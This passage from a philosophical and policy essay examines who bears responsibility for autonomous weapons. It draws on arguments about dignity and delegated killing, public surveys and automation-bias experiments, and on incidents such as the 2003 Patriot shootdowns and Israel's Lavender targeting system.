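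The same rule has a perverse result when limits are tightened. In the farmland example, the captain could foresee a 33% chance of a wrongful attack under the loose limits and only 1.6% under the tight ones. Under this rule, being more careful reduces the responsibility anyone can assign to her and leaves more of it unassigned. It is a mistake to treat the probability of a harm as the maximum share of responsibility a person can bear for it. An officer who knowingly takes a 2% risk can still owe a complete explanation of why she took it.

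There also seems to be an error in the proof. An operator and a drone could react to each other and so form a loop of two. Suppose she sends the drone to a road with one military vehicle and nine civilian ones. She would approve only an attack on the military vehicle, but the drone is equally likely to hit any of the ten, for reasons she can't follow. So x is 0.9, e is 1, and Λ is 0.9. According to the theorem, she can foresee a strike on a civilian vehicle with a probability of at most 10%, but she can foresee it with a probability of 90% by counting the vehicles.

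The proof goes wrong in the step from how little she knows about the drone's choice to how poorly she can predict the result, because that step leaves out how likely the result was to begin with. The final bound omits this base rate, although a formula in the paper's appendix includes it.

Even if the proof were sound, it would not fit most military killings, because it concerns outcomes that only the members of the loop can affect. In war, an official who refuses to approve a weapon prevents everything the weapon would have done, and the chief engineer and the planner can change the outcome too. Johnson and Noorman object to leaving such people out. Under the model, software can also bear responsibility. Two of the three members of the loop in the hospital example are programs. If all three members had equal foresight, the paper's method would assign the programs two thirds of the responsibility,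 but the CCW experts' draft rules out passing responsibility to machines.

The result also depends on the assumption that individuals bear all the responsibility. If their shares only have to add up to half, the threshold for a loop of three rises from 0.67 to 0.83. If a group can be responsible as a whole, the impossibility result no longer holds, as Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge. A state is already responsible as a whole for the unlawful acts of its armed forces, so the theorem doesn't apply to that part of the law.

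The theorem's practical lesson sounds like support for limits, since an organisation that wants individual accountability would have to keep its systems' autonomy below the threshold. Banning certain targets could help by making the machine less likely to do something its supervisor would reject. But the captain's munition is out of contact after launch, so it is not part of a loop during its mission, and the theorem sets no limit on its autonomy. If she could watch it and abort the attack, they might form a loop with a threshold of 0.5. An army could therefore escape the theorem by removing the abort link, one of the safeguards the ICRC most wants to keep.

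So the theorem doesn't support limits on weapons. The remaining argument is that it is unfair to blame people for what they could not foresee. That is a good reason to keep weapons predictable, but Matthias and Sparrow had already made the point without the mathematics.

### When someone will answer and the killing is still wrong

Supporters of limits can reply that focusing only on accountability avoids the question of whether to use the weapon at all. Suppose a general offers to take full responsibility for a weapon that is likely to kill 30 civilians for every unimportant lorry it destroys. She has the authority, understands the weapon and will resign if asked. The attack is still unlawful, and her taking responsibility does not help the 30 civilians. Her offer would still satisfy a ministry that cared only about having someone to blame.

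Sparrow may encourage this mistake by treating responsibility as a requirement of just war. Champagne and Tonkens accept that requirement and offer their blank check as a way of meeting it. If the blank check works, it removes one objection to autonomous weapons, but it does not change the attacker's duties under IHL or resolve any doubt about whether to fight the war.

The reverse charge therefore succeeds against anyone who treats a commander's signature as permission to attack. It is much weaker against the fuller kind of accountability, in which the commander has to explain why she used this weapon and what civilian harm she expected. She can't answer those questions well if the attack was unjustified. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke's theory leads to a similar conclusion. They hold that a machine has no right of its own to act freely, so its user has to lend it hers. If so, a commander can't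 lend a machine the right to make an attack that she would have no right to make herself.

Still, the fuller kind of accountability can miss the most important decision, which is whether to buy the weapon. The captain explains one launch, the planner one set of settings and the engineer one library of signals. Each might have a good answer while nobody has to explain why the army bought a weapon that would kill so many people over thousands of launches. An army could also put that question to a minister before the purchase. If she answered that the weapon is acceptable only at sea, or only against missiles, she would have set a limit.

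## Whether delegating a killing is wrong even when someone answers for it

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would reject any answer the minister gave, at least for weapons that attack people. They think it is wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if it rarely makes mistakes and many officials are ready to explain what happened.

If they are right, accountability can't make the delegation acceptable. A captain might choose her area carefully, keep perfect records and answer every question from the families of the enemy soldiers her munition killed, but she would still have wronged those soldiers. Limits on area and time would only make the wrong less frequent. The remedy would be a ban on targeting people, or a rule that a person must decide on every strike. Philosophers call these arguments deontological, because they judge an act by something other than its results.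 *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, a preprint, points out that some of them support especially strict readings of meaningful human control.

If these opponents are wrong, limits can be justified only by the weapons' risks, so governments would have a reason to relax the limits as the weapons improved.

### The dignity of the person killed

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro argues that states and soldiers have a legal and moral duty not to give a machine the power to start using lethal force by itself. He reads international humanitarian law as resting on the assumption that a human makes the decision to kill. He therefore considers a death that no human decided on arbitrary, even if the victim was a soldier whom a person could lawfully have shot.

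In his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns asked whether it might be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill even if they obeyed the law and saved lives on average. He called this an overriding consideration, meaning that if it is wrong, no benefit can justify using them. On this view, a human being has to make the decision to kill and reckon with each life lost. Delegating the decision removes a moment in which that person might have hesitated. Heyns added that soldiers can be depraved but can also show compassion, whereas a machine built to meet a minimum standard can't exceed it.

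Human Rights Watch argues that a machine can't understand the value of a life because it isn't alive, and that it reduces the people it targets to data points. Some states have also argued from human dignity in the CCW talks, according to the ICRC's 2018 blog post *Autonomous weapon systems*.

Landmines fit the argument well, since nobody gives any thought to the particular person who steps on one. Heyns reports that this was among the reasons for banning them. But the ban doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, even though nobody gives any more thought to the particular driver they might kill.

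Artillery is a harder test for the dignity argument. Suppose an officer orders a barrage on a wood where she believes enemy soldiers are hiding. She doesn't know who they are, and somebody else may walk in before the shells land. She has decided to kill whoever is there. If that decision is enough to satisfy the argument, it is hard to see why a captain's decision to send a munition to search the same wood for ten minutes isn't. Otherwise, the argument condemns a great deal of ordinary warfare, including long-range missile strikes on a headquarters, where the people who launch the missile choose the building but not who is inside.

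Defenders of the argument can reply that the officer fixed the time and place of the attack, on evidence that the enemy was there, while the captain left both partly to the machine. This difference is real, but it is one of degree. A munition that searches one wood for ten minutes is close to a barrage, unlike one that roams a province for a month. So the argument supports limits on area and time better than it supports the claim that every delegated killing is wrong.

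In *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024), the philosopher Maciek Zając objects that nobody has said exactly which duty to enemy soldiers the weapons would breach if they obeyed the law of war. He thinks that obeying this law already respects a soldier's worth as far as possible while he is taking part in efforts to kill people, and that attacking a soldier because he is a soldier is not arbitrary. He also argues that showing an enemy more mercy than the law requires puts other people in danger for that enemy's benefit. This is true of a soldier who will fight again, but less so of one who is fleeing home from a war his side has already lost.

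*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* is more cautious than either side. It leaves open whether such weapons could meet a standard of basic respect and, if so, under what conditions.

### Respect between enemies

Nine years after *Killer Robots*, Sparrow's *Robots and Respect* (2016) offered an argument that doesn't depend on a responsibility gap. He thinks the case for letting machines choose targets in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, and that the theoretical basis for calling the weapons evil in themselves is weaker than some have claimed. He still considers that basis strong enough to support a ban.

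Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even hostility has to be a relation between persons. A soldier who shoots at an enemy should be responding to the fact that he is fighting her. Sparrow thinks this relation is missing when a machine picks the target.

Distance already weakens the relation between attacker and target. The crew that launches a missile at a headquarters never meets the people inside, but it attacks them because they are directing the war. The captain likewise sends her munition after armoured vehicles because their crews threaten her own side, and this is true of every enemy crew the munition might correctly find. If the missile crew's relation to the headquarters staff is enough, the captain's relation to the vehicle crews in a small area seems to be enough as well.

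Someone who accepts the respect argument should probably condemn anti-vehicle mines too. A mine responds to nothing about the driver except the weight of her vehicle, so if the missing relation makes a killing wrong, the mine ought to be at least as bad. Sparrow's definition covers only weapons complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. He wants to exclude simpler automatic systems such as the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships, but complexity can't be what makes the killing disrespectful.

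### Acting for the right reasons

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser focus on motives. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnic group, but who kills only enemies he may lawfully kill. His victims are no different from another soldier's, yet something seems wrong with sending him. They are similarly uneasy about a sociopath who follows the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. An autonomous weapon resembles the sociopath because it can't act for the right reasons either. Some sociopaths get into every army, but Purves and his co-authors think it would be much worse to recruit them as a matter of policy, and buying large numbers of autonomous weapons would be a similar policy.

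They consider the objection a strong reason against using the weapons, but one that other reasons could outweigh, for example if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

They also argue that an ordinary mine doesn't choose its victims, so nobody can complain that it chose them for the wrong reasons. A mine that could tell soldiers from civilians would choose, so the objection would apply to it, although they agree that sparing civilians would count in its favour.

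This answer depends on what counts as choosing. If a munition chooses when it compares a sensor reading with a target profile, then a mine also chooses, though much less well, when it compares a weight with a threshold. If choosing takes more than that, present munitions don't choose, and the only motives to judge are those of the people who built and sent them. People already judge artillery and missile strikes this way, by the reasons of those who fired them.

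Erich Riesen defends this second view in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the American Philosophical Association's blog. He regards the weapon as an extension of human agency. People decide beforehand what counts as surrender and how much civilian harm is acceptable, and the weapon carries out their decisions. Whether it can do so reliably is a matter for testing. This describes the captain's munition well, but it wouldn't describe a machine that bombed surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, and Purves and his co-authors had in mind weapons beyond present technology.

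### The argument from fewer deaths

Sparrow summarises Arkin's reasons for expecting robots to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot can take more risks to confirm its target. It can have better sensors and combine information faster, and it feels no fear or anger. Heyns gives the example of a soldier who meets an unknown figure and shoots at once to save himself. A robot could move closer and fire only if the figure fired first. He also mentions the view that states might be obliged to use robots that followed the law better than people, an argument some human rights groups have made about precision bombs.

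Riesen thinks there is a strong case for autonomous weapons even if they are no better than drones under human control. He starts from Strawser's principle that an army fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to lethal risks it can avoid without losing effectiveness. Riesen extends this to psychological harm and to what he calls moral risk, the danger of becoming culpable for a wrongful death. He adds that an army can accept losing robots, so it can send them on dangerous missions that avoid killing, such as destroying an enemy's rifle instead of shooting him. He claims only that these are strong reasons to keep developing the weapons, and doesn't offer an overall verdict on their use.

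Riesen and Heyns disagree about whether killing should weigh on someone. Heyns thinks it should, and he credits the founding of the United Nations partly to leaders who had personally made the central decisions of a world war. Riesen wants to lift this weight from young soldiers and spread it among designers, testers and regulators. He compares the weight to pain, arguing that it is better for 100 people to suffer one unit each than for one person to suffer 100.

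The comparison works for feelings of guilt but not for blame. If ten officials approve a strike they all know is wrong, each of them may be fully to blame. If nobody feels much about the deaths, the army may cause more of them. Supporters of accountability have as much reason to worry about this as Heyns does.

Critics also doubt that the machines would kill fewer civilians. Sparrow points out that a machine would have difficulty distinguishing a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, or a working tank from a decommissioned one in a playground. Heyns warns that even if each conflict killed fewer people, the total across all conflicts could rise.

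### Ten deaths or five

Suppose a general has to destroy enemy guns outside a town. The attack will kill 10 civilians if people choose each target and 5 if autonomous weapons do. Either way, it will kill 40 enemy soldiers, her own troops will be safe, the attack will be lawful, and she will have to explain the result in full.

| View | Who should choose the targets | What would change the answer |
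|---|---|---|
| Only the number of deaths matters | The machines | The machines killing more civilians than people would |
| Somebody must answer for the attack | The machines, because the general can answer for either method and the law favours the less harmful one | Nobody being able to explain the strikes |
| Delegation is wrong and overrides everything else (the possibility Heyns raises) | People | Nothing |
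| Delegation lacks the right reasons (Purves, Jenkins and Strawser) | People, unless five lives are enough to outweigh the objection | Saving enough lives, though they set no number |
| Delegation is disrespectful enough to justify a ban (Sparrow) | People, if states have adopted the ban | The ban allowing an exception |

The absolute view would give the same answer if people killed 10,000 civilians and the machines killed none, which is very hard to believe. A view with a threshold is more plausible, but its supporters need some idea of where the threshold lies. Let d be how bad it is for a machine rather than a person to select a soldier for death, measured as a fraction of a civilian death. The machines would select 40 soldiers and save 5 civilians, so people should choose the targets only if

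40d > 5, or d > 1/8

Nobody can measure d, but the calculation shows how strong the objection must be to rule out the machines. If d were above 1/4, the general should refuse them even if they killed no civilians, because 40d would be more than the 10 lives they could save.

It also matters who is harmed. Any indignity falls on the 40 soldiers, who will die whether a person or a machine selects them. Five civilians would die so that a person could make the selection. A resident who doesn't know who will be killed faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death if people choose the targets and a 1 in 2,000 risk if machines do, and so would have good reason to prefer the machines.

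Deontologists often say that we may not wrong one person to save others, for example by killing a patient to give his organs to five people. That principle helps less here, because under either plan the army kills the soldiers lawfully and also kills civilians. If the figures are right and there is no other way to stop the guns, I think the general should use the machines.

Real generals would seldom have such figures, and they would often have other options. A person could use the same sensors and make the final choice, which might reduce the deaths to 5 or fewer. The lower toll might also tempt the army to attack more often, which could cancel the gain. Both possibilities are reasons to limit the weapons, but they concern risk and don't depend on delegation being wrong.

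### Who has to prove what

Heyns argued that anyone who wants to use autonomous weapons must show that the specific use should be allowed, and he asked for considerable proof because lives are at stake.

Zając would divide the burden of proof. Defenders of autonomous weapons would have to show through realistic tests that each design can comply with the law of war, and he suspects that many designs based on machine learning will fail. Opponents would have to prove any other objection, basing it on universally accepted values and on standards that apply to other weapons too. He reasons that governments have a duty to protect their citizens, so asking Ukraine, Taiwan or South Korea to give up a powerful weapon means asking them to accept a serious risk.

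Some opponents claim that no autonomous weapon could ever obey the law. Zając offers a counterexample, an uncrewed fighter that attacks aircraft in airspace closed to civilian traffic. Everyone it could hit there is a combatant, and a crew in this kind of combat can surrender only by bailing out. The example answers the legal claim but not Heyns's objection, because his concern extends to the enemy pilot.

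It is fair to ask for tests that apply to every weapon, which is why artillery is a problem for the dignity argument. But Zając assumes that autonomous weapons will bring a large military advantage, and much of the burden of proof he places on opponents depends on this. It would be better for the burden to depend on how much military advantage a ban would take away. Most armies would lose less from a ban on weapons that target people than from one that also covered guns for shooting down missiles, so supporters of the narrower ban have less to prove. Anyone who claims that a machine would kill 5 civilians instead of 10 should also have to provide evidence.

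### What people in nine countries think

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 adults about military AI, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses were non-lethal, such as finding supply routes in satellite images. The researchers classed the other three as lethal: identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and destroying enemy units without human intervention as part of a defence system.

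In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and the fully autonomous system lowest of all. But only in the United Kingdom did its average fall below 4, the middle of the scale. The survey also asked how far people agreed with moral statements about such weapons, again from 1 to 7. The averages for five of the countries look odd side by side:

| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
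|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

On average, Spanish respondents agreed that using such weapons is morally unacceptable, yet rated one of them fairly appropriate. The wording may explain part of this, because people who read about a "defence system" and "enemy units" may not have pictured a machine hunting a person. The two averages may also reflect the views of different respondents. But moral opposition was only fairly weakly linked to people's ratings of the autonomous system. The link with how beneficial they thought AI was in general was about four times as strong. Across all six uses combined, moral opposition made almost no difference to support, while people who were more willing to use military force were more supportive.

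Jungherr and colleagues note that the survey left out Ukraine and other countries in active conflict, as well as Russia and Israel. Many respondents also said they couldn't judge, with about a fifth of Americans and a third of French respondents giving no rating for the autonomous system. Most importantly for the general's choice, the survey measured opposition in principle, not whether people would accept the weapons if they killed fewer civilians, so it doesn't show how many would choose 10 deaths over 5.

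Surveys bear on some of the claims in this dispute, but they can't settle whether delegation is wrong, since most people in all nine countries might be mistaken. Zając wants objections that rest on widely shared values. Strong agreement that machines should never decide on life and death suggests that this objection might do so, although the ratings of the defence system suggest that people don't apply it consistently. The Martens Clause, an old rule of IHL, appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". A survey is some evidence of those dictates, if quick answers to an online questionnaire reflect people's conscience.

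People's opinions matter most to the argument from respect, because whether an act is disrespectful can depend partly on what people take it to express. It would therefore help to know whether soldiers think it is worse to die by a machine's choice than by a human enemy's. The survey sampled the general public and didn't include that question.

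## Whether the human who is named really decides

The operator who approved the strike on the port was named as the person who decided, but she had little real control because she had only ten seconds and the label was misleading. Experiments and past accidents give some idea of how much control actual operators have.

### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation or to miss a danger because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to think it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

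The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 may be an example of algorithm aversion. Crootof says the ship's Aegis system misidentified the airliner, but Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, say that Aegis identified it correctly and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's inquiry found that the ship's recorded data showed a plane climbing along a commercial route, which fits their account better and suggests that blaming the computer would excuse a human mistake.

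Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how much people rely on such advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify aircraft as their own country's or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Whether the advice was right or wrong was random.

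After receiving advice from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background in AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

The curve shows how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to change them. Someone who rarely changes her answer may be checking carefully or ignoring good advice. The top end of the curve is also based on few people. About three quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index of AI background from 0 to 1, and only 25 people correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

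The practice rounds may matter more for accountability. With no time limit and nothing hidden, people correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of 5, while tossing a coin would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has no good reason to reject the adviser's opinion, even if an army names her as the person who decides.

### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice.

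| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which people switched to wrong AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rounds in which people did not switch to correct AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues' reading of the last row as algorithm aversion, equally common in both groups, is doubtful. Only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would mean that people rejected correct advice roughly nine times out of ten. A simpler explanation, suggested by the number of rounds, is that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The figures for wrong advice probably have a similar flaw and so understate how often people gave up a right answer.

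The cadets seem to have resisted bad advice better than the public did. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as thoroughly tested, which is a sensible way to use a machine. The description made almost no difference to the public.

The cadets may have done better because West Point teaches them about AI, but they also differed from the public in nationality, sex, technical education and skill at the task, and they took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues controlled for some of these differences but acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss a danger when the machine raises no alarm. A cadet earning bonus marks in a course is under much less pressure than a crew that thinks a missile is coming.

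### The Patriot shootdowns

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and other missiles. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explains its two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

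The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

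Most of what could have corrected the mistake was missing. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and the cockpit showed no warning. All coalition aircraft used a second, unencrypted set of identification codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's descent matched them.

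Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the system would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

In April another Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had put launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. Hawley reports that radar interference then created a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Its missile searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

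In Hawley's account, an officer gave the order that caused the launch without deciding to fire. According to a press report reproduced by the AI Incident Database, however, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would mean that someone decided to fire based on false information.

Nobody seems to have faced a serious penalty. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. Hawley writes that after the second shootdown, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight. But Central Command's spokeswoman told reporters that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts could be true if commanders rejected the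 board's recommendation.

It was probably right to excuse the soldiers who shot down the Tornado. But the British inquiry listed eight contributory factors, most of which resulted from decisions made far from the battery, and its published summary did not name anyone who had to answer for them. The families learned a good deal about why the crew died, but not who had sent the battery into action without its codes.

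### Lavender

Lavender raises the question of control differently, because it recommends targets but does not attack them. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts by six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers of how the army had used it in Gaza. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. A manual check of several hundred names had suggested Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time.

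The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a December 2024 Washington Post investigation to argue that reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They say the way the army used Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

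If the figure of 20 seconds per target is accurate, an officer could review 180 recommendations in an hour, and about 18 of them would be wrong. Checking that each target was a man would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man it had marked because he shared a militant's name. The officer would formally make each decision but add almost nothing to Lavender's recommendation.

The dispute over timing only partly affects who should be held accountable. If reviewers had 20 seconds, whoever set that pace should explain it, and if they had much longer but commanders had accepted a one-in-ten chance of error, the commanders should explain that decision. In either case, an officer who approved a target despite clear evidence that the person was a civilian would deserve blame.

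Limits on autonomous weapons would not have restricted Lavender, since a person authorised each strike. A government that relied only on such limits could let a machine greatly influence who is killed, as long as a person gave approval afterwards.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

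One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a junior pilot pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point they pushed in opposite directions. When the nose was high enough, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

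Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American headlines still focused on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules encourage this. Under US rules, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot can officially count as having failed.

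A moral crumple zone differs from an ordinary scapegoat because it can arise without anyone intending to shift the blame. An army could create one just by buying a weapon that chooses targets too fast for anyone to check and writing in the manual that the operator is responsible for every strike.

Elish does not think all automated systems do this. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Technicians had typed the commands, but the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The US Navy assigned blame sooner after the USS *John McCain* hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. It first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software (Ding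 2024, *Machine Failing*).

Elish picked well-known accidents to illustrate her idea, so they don't show how common moral crumple zones are. The Patriot shootdowns only partly fit the idea. The tactical director came close to being a moral crumple zone, but the crew that killed the Tornado's airmen and everyone above them escaped blame. An army can protect itself by excusing its operators as well as by blaming them.

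### How people divide the blame

Experiments give Elish some support. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary accidents in which a car killed a pedestrian while a human and a machine shared control. If only one made a mistake, people blamed that one more. If both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. A supervised weapon would often fail because both made mistakes, the machine by picking the wrong target and the supervisor by not stopping it.

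James Igoe Walsh, in *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), reported a survey experiment in which people still held political and military leaders responsible when an autonomous weapon was involved, along with the weapon's designers and programmers. This is closer to the shared responsibility Miller describes than to Sparrow's account, in which nobody answers for the killing.

In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz compared how people judge a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone and an AI, each deciding whether to launch a strike on terrorists that would put a child's life at risk. Only 51% of participants were comfortable morally judging the autonomous drone, while 72% were comfortable judging the AI. Those willing to judge applied the same standard to all three, and more than 80% said the strike should go ahead. But they blamed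 the pilot and the machines differently, apparently because they saw the pilot as part of a chain of command that could justify his decision and were less inclined to see the machines that way.

These studies used imaginary cases, but real public opinion can affect whom an army finds it convenient to punish. If the public readily blames a supervisor for failing to stop a machine, an inquiry will be under less pressure to ask who gave her only ten seconds to do it.

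### Naming someone who can refuse

Naming a responsible person protects civilians or friendly aircrew when it gives her both a reason and the power to prevent a mistake. Suppose the army had named an officer before the invasion of Iraq to certify that each Patriot battery was ready, and had allowed her to keep it out of action if it was not. She would have had good reason to ask about the missing codes. If the army had named her only after the Tornado was shot down, it could have punished her, but she could not have prevented the loss.

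Refusing might have endangered ground troops, because the battery was there to protect them from missiles. Her superior could have overruled her, perhaps rightly, but then he would have had to explain the risk he took.

The same officer could also become a scapegoat if refusing would have ended her career, or if nobody had told her that the codes existed. In the second case, she would fail the tracing condition.

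Accident investigators sometimes ask whether another competent person in the same position would have done the same thing. If nine crews out of ten would have fired at the Tornado, punishing this one does little to protect the next aircraft, because the next crew will have the same training and screen. This crew is more to blame if nine out of ten would have held their fire. The test can mislead when a whole army is careless, and then the people who set its standards should be held accountable.

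Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a case where the right person took responsibility in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). During a long firefight in August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm where the enemy was, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

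Ramos had weighed the reports and could have waited, so he was not a scapegoat. He uses the episode to argue that people should keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work at sea or at high altitude. The episode is better evidence that a person can answer for a decision than that people decide well. He made the wrong decision, and he says software might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports.

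### Training, time and better screens

Supporters of accountability can reply that if the operator lacks knowledge, time or a useful display, the army should provide them rather than excuse her. It can then fairly hold her to account.

The cadets' results are encouraging about training but don't prove that it works. After 2003 the US Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its Patriot courses and taught operators to question how the system had classified a target. Hawley considers this an improvement but not enough. Courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they were fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in later tests of new software, especially when events didn't follow the script.

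What an operator knows from other sources can matter as much as practice with the machine. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands, and refused to report the attack as confirmed, as Malvisi (2026) recounts in *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* He was right, but he had to break protocol, whereas a well-designed procedure would have allowed him to doubt the machine.

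Screen design can encourage such doubt. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people question a machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. A map showing the harbour would therefore probably have helped the operator at the port more than a paragraph explaining how the software had classified the radar.

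A more accurate machine can make people worse at checking it. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In an invented example, one system makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 recommendations, and its reviewers catch 60. A better system makes only 20, but its reviewers trust it more and catch only 2. The better system still leads to fewer wrongful attacks, 18 instead of 40. But its reviewers contribute very little, and it would be odd to hold them mainly accountable for the 18.

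Time is the hardest thing to provide, because armies buy these systems partly to save it. They also want to save staff, which leaves fewer people to notice a mistake. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using the Maven Smart System, an American targeting tool, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war.

After the second Patriot shootdown, the US Air Force stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, and Hawley says the rule in effect took the Patriot out of combat. Luckily, there were no more missiles to shoot down.

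According to SpaceNews, the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriot had been given too much autonomy in Iraq and that its operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. Hawley is less hopeful about human control, because he thinks it is often unreasonable to expect a person to supervise a complex automated system reliably. In practice, he thinks, "positive human control" could mean little more than having somebody at the console.

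He still accepts that a high level of automation is necessary against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which could overwhelm operators who tried to approve every shot. An army can't fairly expect the person at the console to answer for each of those shots, but it can expect the officer who switched the battery to automatic to explain why she did so, what she had done to keep friendly aircraft away, and why she hadn't switched it back sooner.

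## Whether limits hold in war and in treaty talks

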